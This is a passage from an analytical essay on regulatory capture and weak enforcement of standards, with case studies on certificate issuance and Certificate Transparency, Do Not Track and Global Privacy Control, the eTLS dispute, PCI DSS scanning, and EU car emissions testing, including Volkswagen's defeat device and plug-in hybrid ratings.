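2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time, usually a day.
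3. The issuer puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without them.
4. The log adds the entry to a permanent list and publishes a short code calculated from the whole list. Anyone who deletes or alters an old entry changes the code, so outsiders can catch a log that rewrites its history.
5. The bank, or a company it pays, searches the logs for the bank's name. If it finds a certificate that nobody at the bank ordered, it can demand that the issuer revoke it.

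These browsers now reject any certificate missing from the logs, so a forger who wants one accepted has to log it where the domain's owner can see it. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, explains that browser makers could not require logging for every site at once because doing so would have broken large numbers of sites. Chrome announced in 2017 that it would require logging, and mass deployment followed in 2018, according to the PKI Consortium's *Posts by tag Mis-issued*.

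The logs reveal a bad certificate only after the issuer has signed it, and only if someone checks them. Publishing every certificate also reveals the names of internal sites that a company might prefer to keep private. But unlike an audit that the issuer commissions, the logs let people with no connection to the issuer check its work.

In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) used public logs and scans of the internet to do this on a large scale. They turned the Forum's rules and a related internet standard into 220 automatic checks and ran them on 240 million certificates that browsers had trusted. They applied each check only to certificates issued after the corresponding rule took effect, and counted a certificate as faulty if it broke a mandatory rule.

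| Year of issue | Certificates | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The number of faulty certificates fell by a factor of 12. Their share fell by a factor of more than 500, which overstates how much issuers improved, because the total number of certificates grew 44-fold. Three organisations with almost no errors, Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel, had signed 80 per cent of the certificates in use in July 2017. Let's Encrypt had issued 37 million certificates, 13 of them faulty. But nearly half of all issuing organisations, most of them small, got at least a tenth of their certificates wrong.

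Still, a twelvefold fall in the number of errors is an improvement, and most of it had happened by 2015. Chrome's logging requirement came later, so it can't have caused that early fall. The Forum's rules, early scans of the internet and the first logs are all plausible causes, but the yearly totals aren't enough to tell their effects apart.

These checks also cover only a certificate's form. A typical fault was a missing or badly formatted list of the domain names the certificate covered. The fake Google certificate from DigiNotar could in principle have passed all 220 checks, since none of them tests whether the applicant controlled the domain.

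### Removing an issuer

Browser makers can punish an issuer by removing it from their lists of trusted issuers, which makes its new certificates almost useless to public websites. Chrome and Firefox did this to WoSign and StartCom, which had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm.

Symantec was a harder case because so many sites depended on it. Two of its brands, Symantec and GeoTrust, accounted for about 8 per cent of the certificates in use in July 2017, and removing them overnight would have broken millions of connections. That year Google announced that Chrome would withdraw trust gradually, after what Kumar and colleagues call "a long history of problems". In 2024 Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, which had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Entrust had proposed the 825-day compromise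 in 2017, voted against a 398-day limit in 2019, and abstained in the 2025 vote.

Browser makers can carry out such threats because a website can buy a replacement certificate from another issuer. The retailer imagined earlier was in a much weaker position because insisting on a strict standard would lose it a third of its suppliers. Still, the threat may not reach small issuers. Kumar and colleagues found a moderate to strong correlation between faulty certificates and removal by browsers among issuers with more than 100,000 certificates, but small issuers with many faults attracted no more public discussion than other small issuers.

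### Powerful browsers and voteless websites

Shorter certificate lifetimes suited the browser makers that wanted them, so Apple, Google and Microsoft, all far larger than most issuers, were not simply defending the public against a reluctant industry. Gamache found it "beyond puzzling" that the industry had effectively given up checking for revoked certificates while still insisting that issuers revoke them promptly. Shorter lifetimes make up for that weakness, but websites have to do the work of renewing certificates. HARICA suggested that browsers share the burden by displaying warnings for long-lived certificates before rejecting them.

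Supporters of the proposal replied that checking for revocation slows down pages, can reveal which sites people visit and often fails, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. That is a good reason to rely partly on expiry dates, but it doesn't settle how short certificate lifetimes should be or who should pay for shortening them.

Some issuers may profit too. In *Apple to Limit Accepted TLS Certificate Duration to One Year*, Sectigo used Apple's 2020 announcement to promote its subscription service, and it later endorsed the 2025 proposal. Gamache said the proposal "almost seems to be anti-competitive" because it favoured companies with better tools for managing certificates. Ma called this speculative. Gamache later said he did not suspect collusion, but thought smaller companies would have to divert money and staff from other work.

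The theory of raising rivals' costs makes this suspicion reasonable, since the issuers most in favor of shorter certificates seem to have the least to lose from them. Let's Encrypt, the only issuer to support the cut in 2017, already renewed certificates automatically every few months. But it gives them away, so it would not profit from higher prices, and free certificates make it harder for others to charge more. SSL.com says its annual billing has not changed with the new limit, so shorter certificates don't let it sell a customer more years of service. Companies that sell certificate management software have a clearer interest in the change. Gamache offered no figures on prices or market shares, and without them the charge remains unproven.

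Website operators have the strongest complaint. In early 2025 the Forum's working group had 51 issuers, 10 browser makers, 5 associate members and 39 "interested parties", who could comment but not vote and could attend meetings only by invitation. HARICA proposed surveying operators before the vote. The Chrome team refused. It argued that many operators would misunderstand which certificates the rule covered, that those who had already automated would not bother to reply, and that a survey would leave out the people who use the websites.

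The last of these objections is fair, because users bear the risk of a bad certificate and have no vote either. But the others are reasons to design a survey carefully, and the Forum voted without good evidence of what the change would cost. Buypass warned that hospitals and others with old systems might not be able to automate in time. Cisco's representative thought large companies needed until 2030, but Netflix supported the original timetable and said an approved deadline would justify putting staff on the work.

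Browser makers had little to lose from stricter rules. Shorter certificate lifetimes don't reduce their income, whereas a standard that limited the tracking of web users would have threatened the advertising business of at least one of them.

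## When did security and privacy standards settle for less?

Browser makers helped write a standard that would have limited tracking. Microsoft and Apple added a Do Not Track setting to their browsers in 2011, and Google followed in 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, set up a group to define what the setting meant. The group closed in January 2019 without a final standard.

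### A request that companies could ignore

A web page usually comes from several companies' servers. When someone opens a news article, their browser also contacts advertising networks and measurement firms, which can recognise the same browser on other sites and record what its user reads. With Do Not Track switched on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to its requests, telling all these companies that the user preferred not to be tracked.

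W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) describes how a browser sends the signal, but leaves open what a company must do on receiving it. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out those duties. Under these rules, the site a user meant to visit could still collect data about the visit and use it to choose advertisements, but it could not pass the data to outside companies that were barred from collecting it themselves. An advertising network had to stop linking the user's visits to different sites, except for billing, security, debugging and limiting how often a person saw the same advertisement. A company could even disregard the signal entirely if it told the browser so and explained why in its privacy policy.

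The group working on these rules included employees of Adobe, Facebook, Google and Yahoo and a campaigner from Consumer Watchdog, whose interests differed widely. A large site could accept the rules because it would keep its records of its own visitors, but an ad network that reaches people only on other companies' pages stood to lose much of what it sells. W3C standards are voluntary, so a company that disliked a strict text could let the talks drag on and keep tracking people in the meantime. That is probably the main reason the group never agreed on firm duties.

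The group also required the setting to stay off until the user turned it on. The editors argued that companies would respect the signal only if they believed it reflected a deliberate choice. Their argument is reasonable, but the rule also limited how many people would send the signal, and therefore how much advertisers would lose by honouring it.

Browser makers could not enforce Do Not Track the way they enforce certificate lifetimes, because a browser cannot detect what advertising companies later do with their records. The W3C text called for companies to report whether they were tracking, but browsers had no way to verify those reports.

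Members disagreed about why the project failed. An email from W3C's Seltzer quotes both a draft closing notice, which blamed a shortage of W3C members willing to implement the standard, and a suggestion to blame the websites instead. Roy Fielding of Adobe, one of the editors, objected to any talk of willingness, writing that the text might just as well be "too poorly written or just not interesting enough". In *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, Baycloud, a company that had taken part in the group, accused publishers and advertising companies of refusing to respect the signal, and browser makers of barely trying to build the part that recorded users' consent.

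Fielding's explanation could account for the slow progress of the consent functions, which were elaborate, but it explains less well why companies ignored a one-digit signal that browsers were already sending.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, which privacy researchers and others started in 2020, works in much the same way. The browser adds a line to its requests, and scripts on the page can also read the setting. But California law requires businesses covered by its privacy act to honor the setting.

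A business that receives the signal must stop selling or sharing the personal information linked to that browser within 15 business days, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026). If the user is logged in, the business must apply the choice to the whole account. The signal overrides a conflicting setting on the business's site, although the business may then ask the user to consent.

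California's attorney general first settled a case over the signal with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, and later settled with Healthline and Disney. The state's privacy agency has settled similar cases with the retailer Tractor Supply and the youth sports company PlayOn. At least a dozen states now require businesses to honour such signals. California will also require every browser to offer one from 1 January 2027, under an act the governor signed in October 2025, a year after vetoing a similar bill, according to TrueVault's *New CA Law Mandates Support for Opt-Out Signals*. In August 2026 the privacy agency voted to begin formal rulemaking on the signals (Alston & Bird, 2026).

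The California rule is hardly stricter than the W3C group's draft. It limits selling and sharing data, so a site can still collect and use data about its own visitors. The main difference is that ignoring the signal can now cost a company money. California's privacy penalties of all kinds came to more than $4.22 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates* (2026).

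These cases show that regulators catch some offenders, but not how many sites comply. Sites can also comply grudgingly with a legal duty. Since January 2026 California has required sites to confirm that they have honoured the signal, and the web designer Jason Grigsby found many doing so through very confusing cookie banners. He wondered in *GPC Opt Out* (2026) whether the confusion was deliberate.

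### Encryption that the owner can read

In the dispute over TLS 1.3, the firms that wanted a weaker standard lost and then obtained one elsewhere. TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) completed version 1.3 in 2018.

Before they can encrypt anything, the browser and the server have to agree on a key over a connection that someone else may be recording. They can do it with arithmetic, shown here with very small numbers:

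1. Both sides use the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know.
2. The server picks a secret number, 7. It calculates 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The browser picks its own secret, 3, and does the same with 5 to the power of 3. It sends 10.
4. The browser raises 17 to the power of 3 and the server raises 10 to the power of 7. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which is their key.

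An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but needs one of the secrets to get 14. Real connections use numbers so large that working out the secrets is impractical.

Under TLS 1.3, a server is supposed to choose a new secret for each connection and discard it afterwards. This provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who records the traffic today and breaks into the server next year will find nothing there that can decrypt the recording. If the server reused the same secret, anyone who obtained a copy could calculate the key to every connection that used it.

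Under older versions of TLS, banks and other large organisations had given their monitoring equipment a copy of a server's long-term key, which let the equipment read traffic in bulk without interrupting it. Some of these organisations asked the IETF to keep such a method in TLS 1.3. The IETF declined, although most of its participants worked for private firms.

The European standards body ETSI then published a variant called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, in which the server keeps the same secret. ETSI (2018) announced that "eTLS was created by industry, for industry." It argued that data centre operators must inspect encrypted traffic to find faults, detect malware and stolen data, and meet legal duties, and that they might otherwise have to stay on older, less secure protocols. It added that the need usually arises where one organisation controls both ends of the connection.

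That argument is fair for traffic between two machines in the same bank. But the IETF's security directors pointed out in a formal letter (IETF, 2018) that ordinary TLS 1.3 software can connect to an eTLS server without modification. A public website could therefore use eTLS with customers who had never agreed to it. ETSI's design puts a notice in the server's certificate, but a browser that isn't designed to recognize eTLS is unlikely to show the notice to users.

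The directors complained mainly about the name. ETSI had told them in 2017 that it did not plan to call its work TLS, and they thought developers and users would mistake the variant for TLS itself. The name mattered because the firms had done something like the forum shopping described earlier. After the IETF, a demanding body, refused their request, they took it to ETSI, which was more sympathetic. A product labelled "TLS" would also have benefited from the IETF's reputation.

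Supporters of the variant also asked NIST, the American standards agency, to delay its guidelines on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead, according to the digital rights group EFF. TLS 1.3 itself did not change, and ETSI agreed to rename the variant Enterprise Transport Security. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) shows that the protocol was added to the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities in February 2019 because it lacked forward secrecy, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10.

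### The shop that passed with its flaws

The standard for payment cards is much more enforceable than Do Not Track was. The major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, run the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard covers every business that handles card data, from banks to small online shops. A shop that fails to comply can in principle lose the ability to take cards.

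But the networks leave most of the checking to others. An online shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security and hires a company to scan its website every quarter. It sends the results to its acquiring bank, which processes its card payments. Only merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year always need an on-site audit.

The shop chooses the scanning company and pays it, so a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. The bank also has a reason to be lenient, because the shop is its client. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports of penalties between $5,000 and $100,000 a month and recommends an independent supervisor.

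In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested how well the scans work. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. Under the Council's rules, a shop must fix 26 of those 29 to pass. They ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the Council's approved list. After each company's first scan, they fixed only what the company insisted on, ordered another scan and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

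| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because one company used the other's equipment, at about a sixth of the price. All six companies certified a shop that still sent login details and other sensitive information without encryption.

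Some of the flaws are hard to find. None of the six scanners properly detected the two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form, and only one of the four general web scanners that the researchers also tried found either. But five of the six also let through problems they had found, which broke the Council's scanning guidelines. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix.

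The questionnaire can't make up for this. The fullest version has 340 questions. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them, so the bank mostly has to trust the shop on the rest.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real sites that accepted cards, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. Of these sites, 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing, and 43 per cent had two or more. The most common flaw, found on 63 per cent of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. About 14 per cent failed to switch visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5 per cent left a database port open to the internet.

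The 86 per cent figure needs some care because the researchers could not confirm that every site had passed a scan. They assumed so because the sites' banks should have required it. The missing script check also does not by itself let an attacker in, since the attacker must first find a way to tamper with the script. And no site used the default database password. Still, the live sites had some of the same faults that the scanners had let through in the laboratory.

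When Rahaman and colleagues shared their results with the Council, it replied that it regularly warns scanning companies or removes them from its list, and that it updates its tests to stop scanning companies from gaming the approval process. It also passed the paper on to the companies that run those tests. The researchers thought improvement was realistic because the Council controls approval.

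The standard may still have helped despite the weak checks. Park and Hastings criticize its enforcement but cite earlier studies that found it reduces card fraud. Their own comparison with other security rules is less useful because they estimated compliance with Europe's data protection law from the number of fines. By that method, a law nobody enforced would appear to have perfect compliance.

For its *2024 Payment Security Report*, Verizon, which sells security assessments, looked at interim checks that firms undergo some months before their annual assessment. The share of firms with every required control in place fell from 55.4 per cent in 2016 to 14.3 per cent in 2023, although nearly all the firms checked had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon blamed part of the latest drop on the work of moving to a new version of the standard.

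On average, however, the firms in 2023 lacked only 4.5 per cent of the controls. Most were close to full compliance, but missing one control is enough to fail. Many firms therefore seem to fix problems for the annual assessment and let controls lapse afterwards. This is a real weakness because thieves can attack at any time of year, but it does not mean that everybody ignores the standard.

The new version was due to tighten the rules on scripts, the weak spot that Rahaman and colleagues had found most often. From 31 March 2025, online shops would have to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and watch for tampering. Two months before the deadline, the Council dropped these requirements from its simplest questionnaire, which is for shops that leave handling all card data to an outside processor. Alicia Malone, the Council's communications director, said the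 Council was responding to feedback about how complex the requirements were. She stressed in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) that they remained in the standard itself, and that card networks and banks decide what a shop must prove.

Instead of meeting the two requirements, a shop had to confirm that its site was "not susceptible to attacks from scripts". Confirming this may be harder than doing the work it replaced. Camejo (2025) warned in *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes* that a shop unable to confirm it could face many more requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council later explained in *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* that the condition did not apply to shops that send customers to the processor's page to pay.

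The original requirements had critics whose motives differed from those of the firms covered, although the change looks like a retreat under pressure from those firms. The security firm Sansec, in *Merchants left guessing at last-minute PCI-DSS u-turn* (2025), put the cost of commercial tools for meeting the requirements at $15,000 to $100,000 a year. It also called protection in the browser "next to useless", because 99 per cent of the thefts it had investigated began with a compromised server. Sansec sells server protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

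The number of online shops infected with card-stealing code roughly tripled in 2024 to about 11,000, according to the security company Recorded Future, cited in Security Boulevard's *The Payment Page That Passed Your Last Audit Isn't the One Running* (2026). The increase shows why the Council wanted the script requirements, but it can't show whether they would have worked, because they had not yet taken effect.

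## Why did Europe's car emissions tests drift away from the road?

Card networks let an online shop choose the company that scans its website. Europe similarly lets carmakers choose who approves their cars, even though governments wrote the emissions standards. Carmakers had plenty of influence on those standards. Their engineers helped design the test procedures, and their trade associations lobbied the ministries that voted on them. But no carmaker has a vote on the standards, which are law. If state authorship prevents capture, the tests should have stayed close to their purpose.

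### How a car gets its official figure

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval, which is official permission based on tests of sample vehicles. The carmaker can apply to the approval authority of any member state. That authority designates a laboratory to run the tests or watch the carmaker run them, and the carmaker pays for this work. Once one country has approved the model, the others have to accept it.

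A car approved by the most lenient authority in Europe is as legal as one approved by the strictest, and few buyers know which country approved theirs. Carmakers therefore have less reason than the smoke alarm maker described earlier to seek a certificate that customers would believe. An authority that asks for more than the minimum may lose business to other authorities, and research on auditors and inspection garages suggests that this kind of competition makes testers more lenient.

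Until 2017 carmakers tested new models on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Acceleration was gentle and the air conditioning stayed off. A fixed pattern gives repeatable results and puts all cars through the same test, but it also means engineers know in advance exactly what driving will be measured.

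The rules gave carmakers several legal ways to lower their test results. The rollers have to imitate the air and tyre resistance a car meets on the road, and the carmaker measured this resistance by letting a car roll to a stop on a track. A very smooth track and well-chosen tyres reduced the measured resistance, and therefore the emissions in the laboratory. The carmaker could also begin the test with a full battery, so that the engine used no fuel to recharge it, and could declare a CO2 value up to 4 per cent below the measured one.

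*From laboratory to road* (Mock, Tietge and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that the NEDC was never meant to measure average fuel consumption or CO2. But in 2009 the EU set CO2 targets for each carmaker's new cars and used the NEDC to check compliance. Most member states also based car taxes at least partly on the results.

### How far the figures drifted

The real-world gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value:

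gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

If a car's official value is 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre but it emits 150 on the road, the gap is 25 per cent.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has published estimates of the gap since 2012. Its June 2026 study, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used two sources. Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their fuel and mileage, provided usable data on about 302,000 cars. The fuel meters that new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021 provided data on 7.8 million. Combustion cars in the table include hybrids that can't be plugged in.

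| Type of car | Year registered | Official test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | 2001 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 4% |
| Combustion | 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | about 37% |
| Combustion | 2018 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 30% |
| Combustion | 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' records | about 8% |
| Combustion | 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' records | about 12% |
| Combustion | 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 18% |
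| Combustion | 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 401% |

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC between 2017 and 2020. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official value, a gap of 401 per cent.

A growing gap between official and road emissions undermines the CO2 targets, because official emissions fall faster than road emissions. A constant gap would do little damage, since regulators could allow for it when setting the targets. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions from new cars fell by 26 per cent and road emissions by 12 per cent. Between 2018 and 2023, under the new test, official emissions fell by 28 per cent, from 147 to 106 grams per kilometre, and road emissions by 15 per cent. Battery-electric cars account for nearly all of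 that 15 per cent. Among other new cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and road emissions by 1 per cent.

Mock and colleagues suggested that carmakers had made more use of the freedom in the test rules and had added technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road, such as systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still. Wider use of air conditioning probably contributed too. The researchers thought it unlikely that people had changed how they drove.

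The timing suggests that the targets were partly responsible. Official emissions fell by about 1 per cent a year before the EU regulated them and by about 4 per cent a year afterwards, while the gap grew especially fast from 2007. The Netherlands gave large tax exemptions to cars with low official emissions, and those cars had particularly large gaps. Mock and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing carmakers of breaking the law. They estimated that the gap cost an average driver about €450 a year in extra fuel.

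The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) has long objected to such estimates. It argues that no laboratory test can reproduce every driver, road and season, and that a standard test exists to let buyers compare cars under the same conditions. Both points are true and explain why some gap will always remain, but not why it grew ninefold in 15 years.

People who record their fuel use on a website may not be typical drivers either. They might be unusually thrifty or unhappy with their cars. Mock and colleagues replied that any such bias should stay much the same from year to year and so shouldn't affect the trend. The fuel meters later allowed a better check and showed a larger gap than the drivers' records. Díaz and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but think one likely factor is that Spritmonitor covers mostly private cars, while companies register around 60 per cent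 of new cars in Europe. In earlier studies, the gap was about 8 percentage points larger for company cars.

The European Climate Foundation, which supports climate policy, paid for the ICCT study, but the EU's own figures are similar. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) put the gap at around 40 per cent by 2017 and gave its growth as the reason for changing the test.

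The WLTP is longer and faster than the NEDC and has tighter rules. It gives a higher official value for the same car, and the Commission assumes the difference is 21 per cent. On that assumption, a car whose road emissions are 40 per cent above its old official value should be about 16 per cent above its new one, because 1.40 divided by 1.21 is roughly 1.16. The new test therefore narrowed the gap between official values and road emissions without reducing the emissions themselves.

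The gap then began to widen again, though more slowly than it had under the NEDC between 2007 and 2013. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, an earlier ICCT analysis by Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), put the gap at 14.1 per cent for cars built in 2022, a little above the newer estimate from the same website. Drivers' records for 2024 suggest that the gap has stopped growing for now.

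### The car that knew it was in a laboratory

Volkswagen did break the law, but over a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides (NOx). Diesel engines produce these gases, which damage the lungs, and removing them from the exhaust can use extra fuel and wear out parts. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a known pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it turned them down, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

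Engineers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions without looking for fraud. The ICCT had hired them to measure diesel cars on American roads, expecting the cars to be clean because American limits were strict. In 2013 they fitted portable analysers to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California, and one Volkswagen as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the Californian regulator's laboratory.

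Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found too much NOx. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

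American authorities could withhold approval from next year's cars and seek penalties for every car already sold. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. But American approval tests also took place in laboratories, and regulators had missed the software for about six years.

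About 8.5 million of the cars were in Europe, where the law also banned such software. But only the national authority that had approved a model could withdraw the approval, and the Commission had no power to order a recall or fine a carmaker. Germany's authority ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars but didn't fine it. In December 2016 the Commission began legal action against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for failing to penalise the company. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018.

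National authorities had reasons to be lenient. A severe penalty would have drawn attention to their own failure to catch the software, and in Germany it would have fallen on one of the country's largest employers. European law also let carmakers turn down emissions controls when necessary to protect the engine. Several companies used that exception to justify cleaning the exhaust less thoroughly in cool weather, until the EU's Court of Justice began interpreting it narrowly in 2020.

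The EU reformed type approval in a 2018 law that took effect in September 2020. Member states must now test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle. These powers make it riskier to rely on a lenient authority, but carmakers still pay for the tests and choose where to apply for approval.

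### Testing on real roads

Since September 2017 new models have also had to pass a test on public roads. The car carries a portable analyser for 90 minutes to two hours in towns, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic and weather make each trip different, so software can't detect the test from a fixed pattern of speeds.

Carmakers and campaigners argued over how strictly to apply the limits. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. In October 2015, a month after Volkswagen's confession, representatives of the member states agreed to multiply this limit by a tolerance factor for the road test. The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 milligrams, and 1.5 for new models from 2020, which allowed 120. The Commission had proposed lower factors.

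Carmakers said they needed time to redesign their engines, which could justify a temporary allowance. Portable analysers are also less precise than laboratory equipment, but that justifies only a factor that matches the actual measurement error. Later reductions suggest that 1.5 was generous. The EU lowered the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1 for models approved from September 2023, partly because the equipment had improved.

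Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. They won in 2018, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by legislators. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, which left the factors in place without a final ruling on whether they were lawful.

The road test has limits for NOx and particles but none for CO2, so carmakers' climate targets still depend on laboratory results. National authorities must check that cars already in use match their official CO2 values, but a car can do so in the laboratory and still burn far more fuel on the road. The EU therefore relies on the fuel meters to track the gap between laboratory and road.

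For its first results, the Commission could use data from only 617,194 cars, or 7.2 per cent of those registered in 2021. Most manufacturers reported on fewer than 5 per cent of their cars, and Ford's European arm and Mercedes-Benz together supplied 43 per cent of the final sample.

Coverage has improved since. According to the European Environment Agency, the latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans, with data from 58 manufacturers and 22 member states. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for repair, and since 2023 inspectors have also collected them at roadworthiness tests. Without these inspections, all the data would come from the carmakers being monitored. Owners can refuse to share their data.

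### How a plug-in hybrid gets such a low figure

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains, and a petrol or diesel engine. Its official CO2 value depends on an assumption about how much it will run on the battery, called the utility factor:

official value = (electric share × emissions on battery) + (remaining share × emissions on fuel)

If a hybrid emits nothing on the battery and 150 grams per kilometre on fuel, the formula gives 30 grams when 80 per cent of the driving is electric and 105 when only 30 per cent is. If the official value assumes the higher electric share but drivers achieve only the lower one, road emissions exceed the official value by 250 per cent, even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly.

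The example understates the hybrid's emissions, because the engine often helps the electric motor. Hybrids emitted an average of 68 grams per kilometre even in electric mode, according to an analysis reported in CleanTechnica's *Plug-In Hybrids Pollute Almost As Much As Petrol Cars* (2025). If the same hybrid emitted 68 grams instead of zero during the 30 per cent of driving done in electric mode, its overall average would be about 125 grams.

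A carmaker can gain a lot from a high assumed share. If its new cars exceed their average target, it pays €95 for each excess gram, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year (LeRaffl, 2026, *Good on Paper*). For a carmaker above its target, counting the hybrid at 30 grams instead of 105 saves 75 times €95, or €7,125 per hybrid sold. The assumed share also rises with a car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official value even if the owner never plugs the car in.

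Percentages make the gap for plug-in hybrids look even worse than it is, because their official values are so small. In the Commission's data for 2021, petrol and diesel cars exceeded their official values by an average of 32 grams and plug-in hybrids by 100. Plug-in hybrids still emit less than ordinary cars. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study from the Commission's research centre, estimated average road emissions of 131 grams for petrol plug-in hybrids and 166 for petrol cars without hybrid drive.

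Plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road have been rising while their official emissions have been falling. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, used EEA data on 220,000 cars registered in 2024. These cars averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. For cars registered in 2023, the average was 138 grams, against an official 28. electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* reports the ICCT's estimate that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 will emit about 100 million tonnes more CO2 than their official values imply, assuming each car travels 240,000 kilometres.

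### The correction that carmakers wanted to stop

The EU decided to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, from 2025 and from 2027. The first step went ahead. Popa (2026) reported in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* that ACEA and Horse, an engine company founded by Renault and Geely, wanted the second cancelled.

The second step was due to begin with newly approved models on 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission called this a "temporary short-term flexibility" that would let manufacturers invest in better hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal.

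Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) says that member states and the European Parliament can still object to the delay, which would apply retroactively from 29 November. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the vote in the committee of national representatives. The Commission plans to update the assumed share regularly from 2030, using data from the road.

This episode comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's demanding definition of capture. The Commission itself had stated the public purpose in 2024, when it wrote that official values should represent emissions on the road. Its own data showed that the assumption about hybrids was wrong. Carmakers campaigned openly against the correction, and the Commission then proposed to delay it for many of the cars concerned. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the decision, because governments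 also feared for jobs as Chinese manufacturers gained market share in Europe.

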